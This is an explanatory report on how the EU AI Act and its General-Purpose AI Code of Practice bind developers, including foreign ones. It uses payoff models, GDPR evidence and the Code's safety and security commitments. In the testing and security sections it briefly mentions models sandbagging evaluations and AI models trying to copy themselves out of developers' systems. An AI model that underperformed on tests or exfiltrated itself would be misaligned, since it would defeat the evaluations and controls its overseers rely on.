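# The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI as a Test of Uniform Assurance Obligations

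## What is the Code of Practice, and what does it test?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to how developers of large AI models can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published it on 10 July 2025. The duties themselves are binding on any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists most of the leading US developers as signatories, including xAI for one chapter only. Meta and the Chinese developers were not on the list in September 2026.

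Safety work takes time and money, so an AI developer that does it may fall behind competitors that don't. A law that binds all developers could remove that worry. The AI Act is meant to reach them all by attaching duties to selling in Europe, which they all want to do. The Code tests whether duties attached to market access can bind developers widely enough to remove the worry.

### The binding rules

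The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Many of its rules cover AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. Chapter V covers models, the trained components inside those products. A model becomes a system when someone adds parts such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's answers to stakeholders' questions. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which can act on their environment as well as answer questions. Agents typically contain a general-purpose model, so the rules for models affect them too.

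The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. Because this definition is hard to apply to a particular model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is about the amount of computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. Some models that meet these criteria still don't qualify, and some that don't meet them do. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify even if its training took 10^24 operations. The guidelines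 are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the EU market means making it available there for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes making it available as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app.

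A smaller tier above the general one covers models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most capable models and could do damage on a large scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is still not among the most capable, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also place a model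 below the threshold in this tier.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the 10^25 threshold reflects the technology of 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The text of the Act as of July 2026 still has 10^25. For a common minimum, a threshold that is too low is a smaller problem, because it only brings in more developers than necessary. A highly capable model that needs little computation to train is a bigger problem, because it would be covered only if it were designated.

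Every provider has four main duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists them:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation, and to hand this to the authorities on request;
- to give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
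- to publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of freely licensed open-source models escape the first two, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

For that tier, Article 55 adds four more obligations, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the consolidated text of July 2026. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with "an adequate level" of cybersecurity.

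Article 53 is largely about paperwork and copyright, so a common minimum of safety evidence would have to come mostly from Article 55, which covers only a small number of companies.

All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, when Chapter V of the Act began to apply. Article 101, which contains the fines for these providers, did not apply until a year later, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties also began on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out. Amendments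 in July 2026 changed the timetable for other parts of the Act but not these dates.

The gap affects how to interpret the record so far, because for a year developers had legal duties but no prospect of a fine. The Commission had also said it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith.

### Where the Code fits in

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and the Code fills in the detail. Article 55, for example, requires a company to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but gives very little guidance on which tests to run or when the company has done enough. The Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and cover every provider, while its Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and covers only the systemic-risk tier.

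*Article 56* of the Act called for such a code by 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code existed by 2 August. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including academics, safety experts, rightsholders, civil society groups and model providers. The text arrived ten weeks late, which left the Commission about three weeks to accept it or impose its own rules. On 1 August, the day before the duties began, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board, through which the member states take part in applying the Act, separately assessed the Code and also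 found it adequate.

This endorsement did not turn the Code into law. A provider can show that it meets its duties by following a code that the authorities have found adequate, by complying with a harmonised European standard once one exists, or by demonstrating "alternative adequate means", the Act's phrase for any other method that the Commission assesses and accepts. Only the standard brings a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming the provider has met whatever duties the standard covers. Signing the Code brings a weaker benefit, which the Commission describes as less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods of proof. The Act lets providers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published.

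A company that declines to sign the Code gives up one way of showing that it complies with the law, but it must still meet all the obligations in Article 53 and, if its model is in the upper tier, all those in Article 55.

### Why developers might skip the work

From here on, "assurance" means externally checkable evidence that a developer has assessed a model's risks and kept them acceptable. A developer's private confidence in its model does not count, nor does a test whose results no outsider can examine. An assurance floor is the minimum assurance that every competing developer must provide.

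Producing this evidence is expensive. The developer pays for the evaluations and for the people who attack the model, and it may have to delay a release while they work. Much of the benefit goes to others, especially the people an accident would have hurt. Competition may then lead developers to do less assurance, even where all of them would like to see more of it.

Suppose two developers have similar models. If both do the assurance work, each earns 10. If only one does it, the other gets to market sooner and at lower cost and earns 12, while the careful one earns 6. If both skip it, neither gains a lead, customers trust the products less, and each earns 8. These numbers are illustrative.

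| | B does the work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A does the work | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| A skips it | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

If B does the work, A earns 10 by doing it too and 12 by skipping it. If B skips the work, A earns 6 by doing it and 8 by skipping it. A therefore earns 2 more by skipping, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both skip and earn 8 each, although both would have preferred the 10 they would have earned if both had done the work. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither developer is reckless.

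If a regulator fines developers 3 for skipping the work, skipping against a careful rival earns 9 instead of 12, which is less than the 10 from doing the work. Skipping against a rival that also skips earns 5 instead of 8, which is less than the 6 from doing the work. Doing the work is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both developers do it and neither is fined. Each earns 10, more than the 8 it earned without the rule, so a developer could sincerely ask for a law that binds itself, provided that the law also binds its rival.

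If the penalty applies only to A, the result is very different. A does the work, for the reasons just given. B has no penalty to fear and skips, as before. A ends up with 6 and B with 12. A is worse off than it was with no rule at all, when it earned 8, and has good reason to lobby against the rule or look for a way around it. (The public may still prefer one careful developer to none. The table counts only what the developers earn.)

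The example leaves out some factors that could reverse its result. If business customers paid 3 more for a model with assurance, the work would be profitable and no law would be necessary. Developers that compete year after year may also keep doing the work without the threat of a fine, because each fears that if it takes a shortcut, a rival will do the same. That seems less likely to last when there are many developers and none can see how much testing the others do. The example gives a reason to expect that competition erodes assurance, but how strong the effect is among real developers is an empirical question.

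### What a floor needs in order to hold

Five conditions follow from the example. They are the yardstick for the Act and the Code.

1. Coverage of all competitors. A developer outside the rule collects the 12, and the developers inside it pay for that.
2. Common content. Suppose the rule binds both developers, but the regulator accepts from B a thin file that costs almost nothing to produce. B then earns close to 12 and owes no penalty. The Act's third route, alternative adequate means, is the obvious place for this to happen.
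3. Checking by someone other than the developer. The penalty of 3 worked because it was certain. If skipping comes to light only half the time, the expected penalty is 1.5, which is less than the 2 that skipping gains, and skipping pays again. With a fine of 3, the regulator has to catch more than two skippers in three. A developer that marks its own work will not catch itself.
4. A sanction that costs more than compliance. In the example this means more than 2, after allowing for the chance of escape. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the Act's ceiling for fines as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That sounds like a lot, but the relevant comparison is with what a developer saves by skipping, which could include several months' head start on a rival.
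5. No cheap way out. A developer can avoid the penalty by keeping its model out of Europe. It then earns 12 minus its lost European business, against 10 for staying and complying, so leaving pays if that business is worth less than 2. Withdrawal is only the most visible exit. Arranging a release so that it falls outside a legal definition might cost far less.

A floor needs all five. Even a very large fine has no effect on a competitor the rule does not cover, and complete coverage achieves little if nobody examines the evidence.

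Even a floor that met every condition would impose uniform duties without guaranteeing a uniform level of safety. Article 55 gives each provider in the upper tier the same tasks, but it sets no maximum probability of disaster, and what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity is a matter of judgement. Two developers could carry out every task and still release models that differ considerably in how dangerous they are, because one model is more capable or one company tolerates more risk. Financial reporting is similar. A healthy company and one close to bankruptcy follow the same accounting rules, which are useful because they help outsiders tell the two apart. Conversely, if two models are equally safe but only one developer has run and documented the tests that Article 55 requires, the other developer is still in breach.

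## Why would access to the European market bind a foreign developer?

Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, where EU officials have no authority. The EU controls only entry to its own market, so a foreign developer has to decide whether its European customers are worth the work of complying.

### How the Act reaches companies abroad

Article 2 of the EU AI Act extends the law to providers based outside the EU, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) adds that this applies to free models as well as paid ones.

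For AI systems, the Act also places duties on European importers and distributors. According to the law firm Freshfields, those roles do not exist for general-purpose models, so no European middleman shares the developer's responsibility. Instead, Article 54, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a model on the market. The representative's tasks, listed in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, include checking that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties under Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55. The representative also keeps the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market.

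This gives the AI Office an address in Europe and a set of documents, but it does not ensure that the Office can collect a fine from a company with no European assets. Frankenreiter (2022) points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that a government may be unable to enforce its law against a business with no presence or property on its territory, and that foreign courts can refuse to enforce judgments that conflict with their own country's fundamental values. The EU's power over a distant developer comes mainly from the developer's wish to keep selling in the EU.

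### From California to Brussels

The idea that a large market can export its rules began with cars. California set stricter emission limits than other American states, and in the usual telling carmakers found it cheaper to build one clean car for the whole country than a special one for California. The political scientist David Vogel is usually credited with naming this the "California effect" in a 1995 book. Frankenreiter explains that Vogel actually described companies that already had to meet a strict standard in one place and lobbied for similar rules elsewhere, so that their competitors would have to meet it too.

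Both mechanisms reappear in the "Brussels effect", which the legal scholar Anu Bradford described in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. In the de facto version, companies apply EU rules worldwide by choice. In the de jure version, other governments copy the rules. Bradford gives five conditions for the EU to regulate the world on its own:

- its market is large;
- it has the regulatory capacity to write rules and enforce them;
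- its standards are strict;
- the targets of the rules are "inelastic", meaning that they cannot easily move out of reach;
- the product or conduct is "non-divisible", meaning that it costs too much to follow one standard in Europe and another elsewhere.

An assurance floor requires slightly less than this. Every serious competitor must want the European market enough to produce the evidence, and that evidence must cover the models the competitor sells everywhere. Europe doesn't need to be stricter than everyone else, since a rule that other countries share binds companies just as well. Companies also don't strictly need to treat customers in Ohio as they treat customers in Spain.

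Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to the AI Act when it was still a draft. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell its EU-compliant product everywhere or keep a second, non-compliant one for the rest of the world. It will sell the compliant product everywhere if doing so loses it less profit abroad than maintaining two products would cost. The loss abroad could come from customers who like the compliant product less, or from compliance costs that grow with the number of users, such as the wages of human overseers.

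They also broadened Bradford's market size condition to include other features of the market, because a few multinational companies are more likely to spread a rule than many local ones. They replaced her non-divisibility condition with a comparison between the cost of offering one product and the cost of offering two, which allows for products that can be split into separate versions at extra cost.

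Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast that parts of the Act would have a de facto effect, especially on large US technology companies with "high-risk" systems such as medical devices. They thought this most plausible for requirements on risk management, record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission's original draft contained no rules for general-purpose models, but they thought an effect on such models was plausible if the final law covered them, which it now does, and if compliance meant changing the underlying model. They expected much less effect on Chinese companies, because the dominant ones mostly sold at home and the few that sold abroad already kept separate products.

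### Do frontier models meet the conditions?

Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the world AI market in three ways. Spending data for 2021 put it at 20 percent ($17 billion out of $85 billion), though the $17 billion included European countries outside the EU. The second estimate, 22 percent, used the Commission's assumption that AI would follow the software market. The third, 15 percent, was the EU's share of world output. These estimates predate ChatGPT and cover every kind of AI, so they are a weak guide to the size of today's market for frontier models, and any one developer's European share could be very different. If the true share is still around a fifth, few companies would willingly give it up.

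The best precedent for the EU's capacity to enforce such rules is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Its enforcement record is mixed. The authorities issued about 91 fines in the first year and had reached 990 by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon. But much of the work on large technology companies fell to the Irish regulator, because their European headquarters are in Ireland, and a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98 percent of the major cases referred there were unresolved. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) counts 833 fines across the EU by March 2026 for using personal data without a sufficient legal basis, worth just over €3 billion. The AI Act avoids the Irish bottleneck for general-purpose models by putting a single office in charge of all of them,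 though this does not settle whether that office has enough people and expertise.

**Strict standards.** Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be stricter than the United States, but thought China might go further than the EU in some areas, as it already had with recommendation algorithms. Some American states have since passed laws that resemble parts of the Code. These laws weaken the case for a purely European effect, but they support a common minimum standard because a developer that must do similar work at home saves less by avoiding Europe.

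Consumer demand is an inelastic target for regulation because consumers will not move to another continent to use a chatbot. Businesses are more mobile, and a bank with offices in London and Frankfurt could perhaps run some of its AI work from London. If a developer leaves Europe, its former customers there can switch to a model from a company that stayed. The weak point is on the supply side, where Siegmann and Anderljung warned that developers might launch elsewhere first and bring products to Europe later, shrinking the market without anyone formally leaving it.

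For frontier models, **non-divisibility** is the condition that varies most from one duty to the next. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for a change that a company must make near the start of development. If a rule affects the training data, a separate European version requires training a second model, at enormous expense. If a company can comply by changing the finished product, it can cheaply limit the change to one region. Tesla, for example, cut back its driver-assistance features in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be filtering answers only for European users.

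Most of the duties in Article 55 concern the model itself. When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, the results apply in every country. Protection against theft also has to cover every copy, because securing a model in a Frankfurt data centre is pointless if the same model can be stolen from one in Virginia. Safeguards added at release can more easily vary by country.

### What a developer would choose

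A hypothetical large American developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion a year, a fifth of it from Europe. At a profit margin of 30 percent, it earns €12 billion, including €2.4 billion from Europe. Complying with the EU rules costs it €100 million a year. Running a separate European version would cost another €200 million. The maximum fine, 3 percent of turnover, would be €1.2 billion.

A second foreign developer has a turnover of €2 billion and the same margin, so it makes a €600 million profit. Only 1 percent of its sales are in Europe, and they bring in €6 million of that profit. It faces the same costs for compliance and for a separate version. Its maximum fine is €60 million. All these numbers are illustrative.

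| Yearly profit, in € million | Large developer | Developer with few European sales |
|---|---|---|
| Complies worldwide | 11,900 | 500 |
| Makes a separate European version | 11,700 | 300 |
| Leaves Europe | 9,600 | 594 |
| Ignores the law, no fine | 12,000 | 600 |
| Ignores the law, maximum fine | 10,800 | 540 |

Compliance would have to cost the large developer €2.4 billion, 24 times the assumed figure, before leaving the European market made sense. A separate version for Europe would make sense only if complying everywhere reduced the company's profit abroad by more than €200 million. That is only about 2 percent of what it earns outside Europe, so a rule that made the product noticeably worse could justify a separate version.

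The serious temptation is to stay in the European market and ignore the law. This saves €100 million but risks a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, so it pays only if the chance of that fine is below about 8 percent (100 divided by 1,200). If the company expects a fine of only a quarter of the maximum, €300 million, the break-even chance rises to about 33 percent. If the company instead faced the full fine and an order to withdraw the model that eliminated a year of European profit, it would lose €2.4 billion in profit, twice the amount of the fine. The total loss would be €3.6 billion, and the break-even chance would fall below 3 percent.

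For the developer with few European sales, complying is worse than leaving the market, and worse than ignoring the law even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. Ignoring the law is better than leaving if the chance of that fine is below 10 percent, and a company without European assets might doubt that the EU could ever collect it. The developer would comply only if compliance cost less than the €6 million it earns in Europe, or if it hoped to sell much more there in future.

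A developer with few or no sales in Europe can still compete with a large one everywhere else. If its models are nearly as good, it puts companies that take precautions at a disadvantage, because the EU's obligations don't cover it. Market access binds companies roughly in proportion to what they sell in Europe, and the companies that sell the most there may not be the ones with the most dangerous models.

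### What compliance costs

The €100 million in the example may be much too high. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost at between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build a model. The Future Society, a think tank that was arguing for stricter rules at the time, built the estimate from three parts. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed:

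- five extra staff testing the model for three months at San Francisco salaries, which came to €362,500;
- an outside evaluation for about €101,000, based on interviews and on costs in other regulated industries;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, based mainly on the Commission's own figures for high-risk systems.

The total is about €820,000, against an investment of €61 million. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, testing takes longer and outside evaluation costs more, but the total rises only to about €1.4 million, against an investment of €2 billion.

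These figures are estimates of the cost of complying with an early version of the rules, Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 text. The Future Society chose it as the most demanding proposal under discussion and treated it as an upper bound. That was reasonable then, but the Code's safety chapter did not yet exist, and The Future Society describes its method as back-of-the-envelope. The estimates also cover only work that companies were not already doing, so they exclude the large testing teams that the leading developers had built for their own reasons.

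Other published estimates concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the Commission expected the draft Act to add a theoretical maximum of 6 to 10 percent to investment in such systems, while its own commissioned study put the figure at up to 17 percent. Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The same article notes that the Code gives no figure for its own cost and says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks deserves a significant investment of time and resources. None of these estimates covers the Code or the final Article 55.

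If compliance cost €1.4 million, The Future Society's highest figure, the large developer would gain from ignoring the law only if its chance of the maximum fine were about 0.1 percent or less. Even the developer with €6 million of European profit would do better to comply than to leave the market.

But delay may cost more than staff and paperwork, and a developer in a close race probably worries about it more. The large developer earns €200 million a month in Europe. If waiting for an evaluation delayed a new model by one month and lost the company a tenth of that month's profit, the delay would cost €20 million, about 14 times The Future Society's highest estimate. If the company held back the launch worldwide, the loss would be five times larger.

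The burden seems to fall harder on small developers. In The Future Society's figures, compliance takes 19 times as large a share of the investment in the smaller model as in the larger one, because much of the work is the same whatever the model's size. Siegmann and Anderljung expected large companies with existing compliance departments to keep investing in Europe while smaller ones cut back. Evidence from the GDPR offers some support for this. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues found in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* that most suppliers of web technology lost market share after the law took effect, while Google, the largest, gained. Johnson (2023) reviewed the economic literature in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and found that most of it documents harm to firms, including to competition and innovation.

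The AI Act reduces the problem by reserving its most expensive duties for the systemic-risk tier. The Future Society estimated that a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations required an investment of about €234 million in 2023, and that compliance would account for 0.42 percent of it. A company that can raise that much money can afford the testing, though reaching the threshold costs less as computing gets cheaper.

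### What foreign companies did about the GDPR

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, is the closest precedent. It also covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe, it carries fines of up to 4 percent of turnover, and it has been in force long enough for researchers to measure its effects.

When the GDPR took effect, Google and Facebook announced changes that applied to users everywhere, and many observers took this as proof of the Brussels effect. To check whether other companies had done the same, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were sites popular in the United States and run from outside the EU, and the rest were aimed at users in Germany and the UK. Many of the American policies changed around May 2018, but their average length grew by only about 17 percent between April and July, against 60 percent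 for the European ones.

Longer policies don't always give users more rights, so coders checked part of the sample by hand for nine items that the GDPR requires, such as the right to have personal data erased. They noted whether each item applied to everyone or only to Europeans. In October 2018, 52 of 150 American sites met most of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did for American users.

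Amazon rewrote its European policies and left its American one unchanged. WhatsApp did the same, although its owner, Facebook, had applied its own changes worldwide. Pinterest showed everyone the same text but reserved several rights for Europeans. Frankenreiter concludes that treating European and American users differently is usually cheap, and that the companies that applied their changes worldwide probably had other motives, such as good publicity. The WhatsApp case is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that cost determines which approach a company takes, since one corporate group took both at the same time.

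A company may, however, behave better or worse than its privacy policy promises. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), the journal version of the study by Peukert and colleagues, measured what websites did. It tracked the requests that more than 110,000 websites sent to outside companies, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites cut these requests substantially. Sites that the GDPR did not legally bind also did so, which is the best evidence for a worldwide effect.

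Both results could be true. A programmer who removes an advertising tool from a site's code may well remove it for every visitor, whereas a lawyer can limit a right to Europeans with one sentence. Some of the fall might also have happened without the GDPR. Johnson warns that a suitable control group is hard to find. The GDPR could affect websites all over the world, so researchers had no obvious set of unaffected sites for comparison.

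More recent measurements favour the view that companies split their products when they can. Yu and colleagues visited the same 525 popular websites from ten countries. On visits from Germany or Spain, the sites made on average 50.5 percent fewer connections to trackers, the companies that record people's activity across the web. Only 28 percent of the sites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries. They see a moderate Brussels effect in the banners but think EU law mostly acts as a "Brussels shield", which protects people inside Europe and does little for anyone else. *RegTrack* (2026) found the same pattern. On sites with no detectable banner, it recorded 8 to 10 advertising and tracking domains on visits from EU locations and 37 to 58 on visits from elsewhere.

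Eight years of experience with the GDPR therefore give little reason to expect developers to extend European safeguards worldwide out of convenience. A website can use a visitor's internet address to decide whether to switch off its trackers, and a chatbot can do the same with a filter. Evidence about what a model can do is harder to confine to one region. If a developer tests a model for the AI Office and finds that it can help someone build a biological weapon, the finding also applies to the copy it sells in Texas. The developer can avoid producing that evidence for Europe only by keeping the model out of Europe or by offering it there in a way the law does not cover.

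## What must a developer of the most advanced models do under the Code?

If safety evidence is hard to confine to Europe, the amount the Code requires matters a great deal. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models in the systemic-risk tier, with ten commitments and four technical appendices over 40 pages. Keeping every commitment is not "conclusive evidence" that a developer has complied with the Act.

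In a hypothetical example, a developer that has signed the Code crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations with a model on 1 March and plans to release that model on 1 September.

### The Framework

The developer has until 15 March to notify the Commission that it has crossed the threshold. If it notifies on that day, it has four weeks, until 12 April, to approve a Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models. The Framework must also be ready two weeks before release, which matters only for a developer that notifies late in training. The developer must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the Framework.

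The Code fixes the headings of this document. The developer has to describe:

- the points during development at which it will run quick, lighter tests;
- the levels of risk it distinguishes, and the safeguards that each level would call for;
- when it expects its models to reach the next level, with the assumptions behind the estimate;
- who in the company is responsible for what;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to go ahead;
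- how it will update the Framework.

The developer largely decides what goes under each heading. For example, it may schedule the quick tests by date, amount of computation or stage of training, as long as it justifies the choice. Within five weeks of the Code's release, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template with example wording for some parts and placeholders for others.

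At least once every 12 months after release, the developer must check whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the developer has followed it. A serious incident or a big change in how the developer builds models can bring the check forward. The developer may rewrite the Framework, including the risk levels, but must log what it changed and why.

### Which risks to examine

Every signatory must examine four risks, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

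- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model could make it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or make the attack much worse.
- **Loss of control.** Humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
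- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer then looks for further risks itself under five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples in the appendix range from privacy to concentration of power. The developer judges which of these risks are systemic, which requires, among other things, that they have a significant impact on the EU market. It also decides how many scenarios to write for each risk and in how much detail.

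The split between four compulsory risks and an open list came out of a dispute during drafting. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights, and calls the result a compromise. The compulsory list consists largely of traditional AI safety concerns, and rights appear in it only under manipulation. *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, is more positive. ALLAI notes that the final text dropped language that played down fundamental rights, and that developers now have to consider them when they look for risks. Both accounts are accurate, but developers could still reach different conclusions about whether discrimination is a systemic risk of their models, while all of them must address biological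 weapons.

### Testing the model

For each risk, the developer gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. For a scenario in which someone with basic laboratory training tries to produce a dangerous virus, the developer might ask the model questions about virology or run an "uplift study", which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The Code lists these and other methods as examples but requires none of them. It does require some open-ended testing, to catch behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

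The requirements for test quality are stricter. Tests must be "at least state-of-the-art", and other researchers should be able to reproduce them. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. They must at least match the effort of a plausible attacker, which may include retraining the model or giving it tools. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model performs worse than it can because it detects a test. Where appropriate, testers get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

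Even a good test leaves developers with choices about how to count the results. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses one during a test of its abilities, the testers can't tell whether it was unable to help or only unwilling. OpenAI made the cautious choice and counted refusals as successes, which assumes that the model could have done the task. A developer that counted them as failures would report a less capable model from identical test results. Martino Lena objects that nothing marks such a decision as a judgement about whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities.

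A developer can express its final risk estimate in almost any form. It may give a probability distribution, a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or just the word "moderate". Two developers who both write "moderate" could have very different probabilities in mind.

### When outsiders have to test it

In addition to the developer's own tests, independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk. "Independent" means that they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially and reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security. The Code allows two exceptions.

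The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from small increases that add no material risk), and no other known difference would materially raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship usually couldn't, because developers build flagships to score higher. The earlier model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment itself, but the Code waives this for models on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

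The second exception applies when the developer searches for qualified evaluators but finds none. It must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still appoints none, it may proceed but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

interface, a European think tank on technology policy, called for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The second exception is close to that. The first goes further, and it depends on the developer's own comparison of its models. ALLAI welcomes the requirement but sees "potential loopholes". How serious they are depends partly on the supply of evaluators, because a developer can only use the second exception while qualified ones are scarce.

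The requirement had support among specialists before the Code existed. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 survey of 76 experts, covered 27 possible measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 62 and 87 percent of the experts agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective.

The AI Office is still deciding which external evaluators count as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The Office plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, but warns that its views may change. A shared scoring system would make it harder for a developer to choose a friendly evaluator or claim that it could find no suitable one.

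An evaluator tests the model and reports its findings, but the developer decides whether to release it. After release, the developer must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The developer may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules of access, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

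### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 has the greatest influence on whether a model reaches the market. In its Framework, the developer has defined "systemic risk tiers", or levels of danger. For biological weapons, a low tier might cover models that explain textbook material, and a high tier might cover models that can guide a novice through the whole process of making a weapon.

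Samwald and colleagues require these tiers to be measurable and to describe what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. A developer must use tiers for the four compulsory risks, but may choose another kind of criterion for other risks if tiers don't suit. It must then leave an "appropriate" safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves after release or users find a way around the safeguards.

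The developer decides where each tier begins, which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards. It may then "only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if it has found the risks acceptable by these criteria. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

### Safeguards and security

The developer chooses most of its safeguards. The chapter's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, and giving only vetted users access at first. The chapter requires safeguards to be appropriate to the way the developer releases the model and to withstand people who try to break them.

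The security rules, which cover protecting the model from theft, are much more specific. The developer must protect the model against, at a minimum, insiders and "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves outside the developer's systems. The rules do not name hostile governments, so a developer has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack.

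One appendix lists security measures, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security and a check at least every six months on who has access to the model. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. It may also skip the whole security commitment for a model less capable than one whose parameters anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

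### The Model Report

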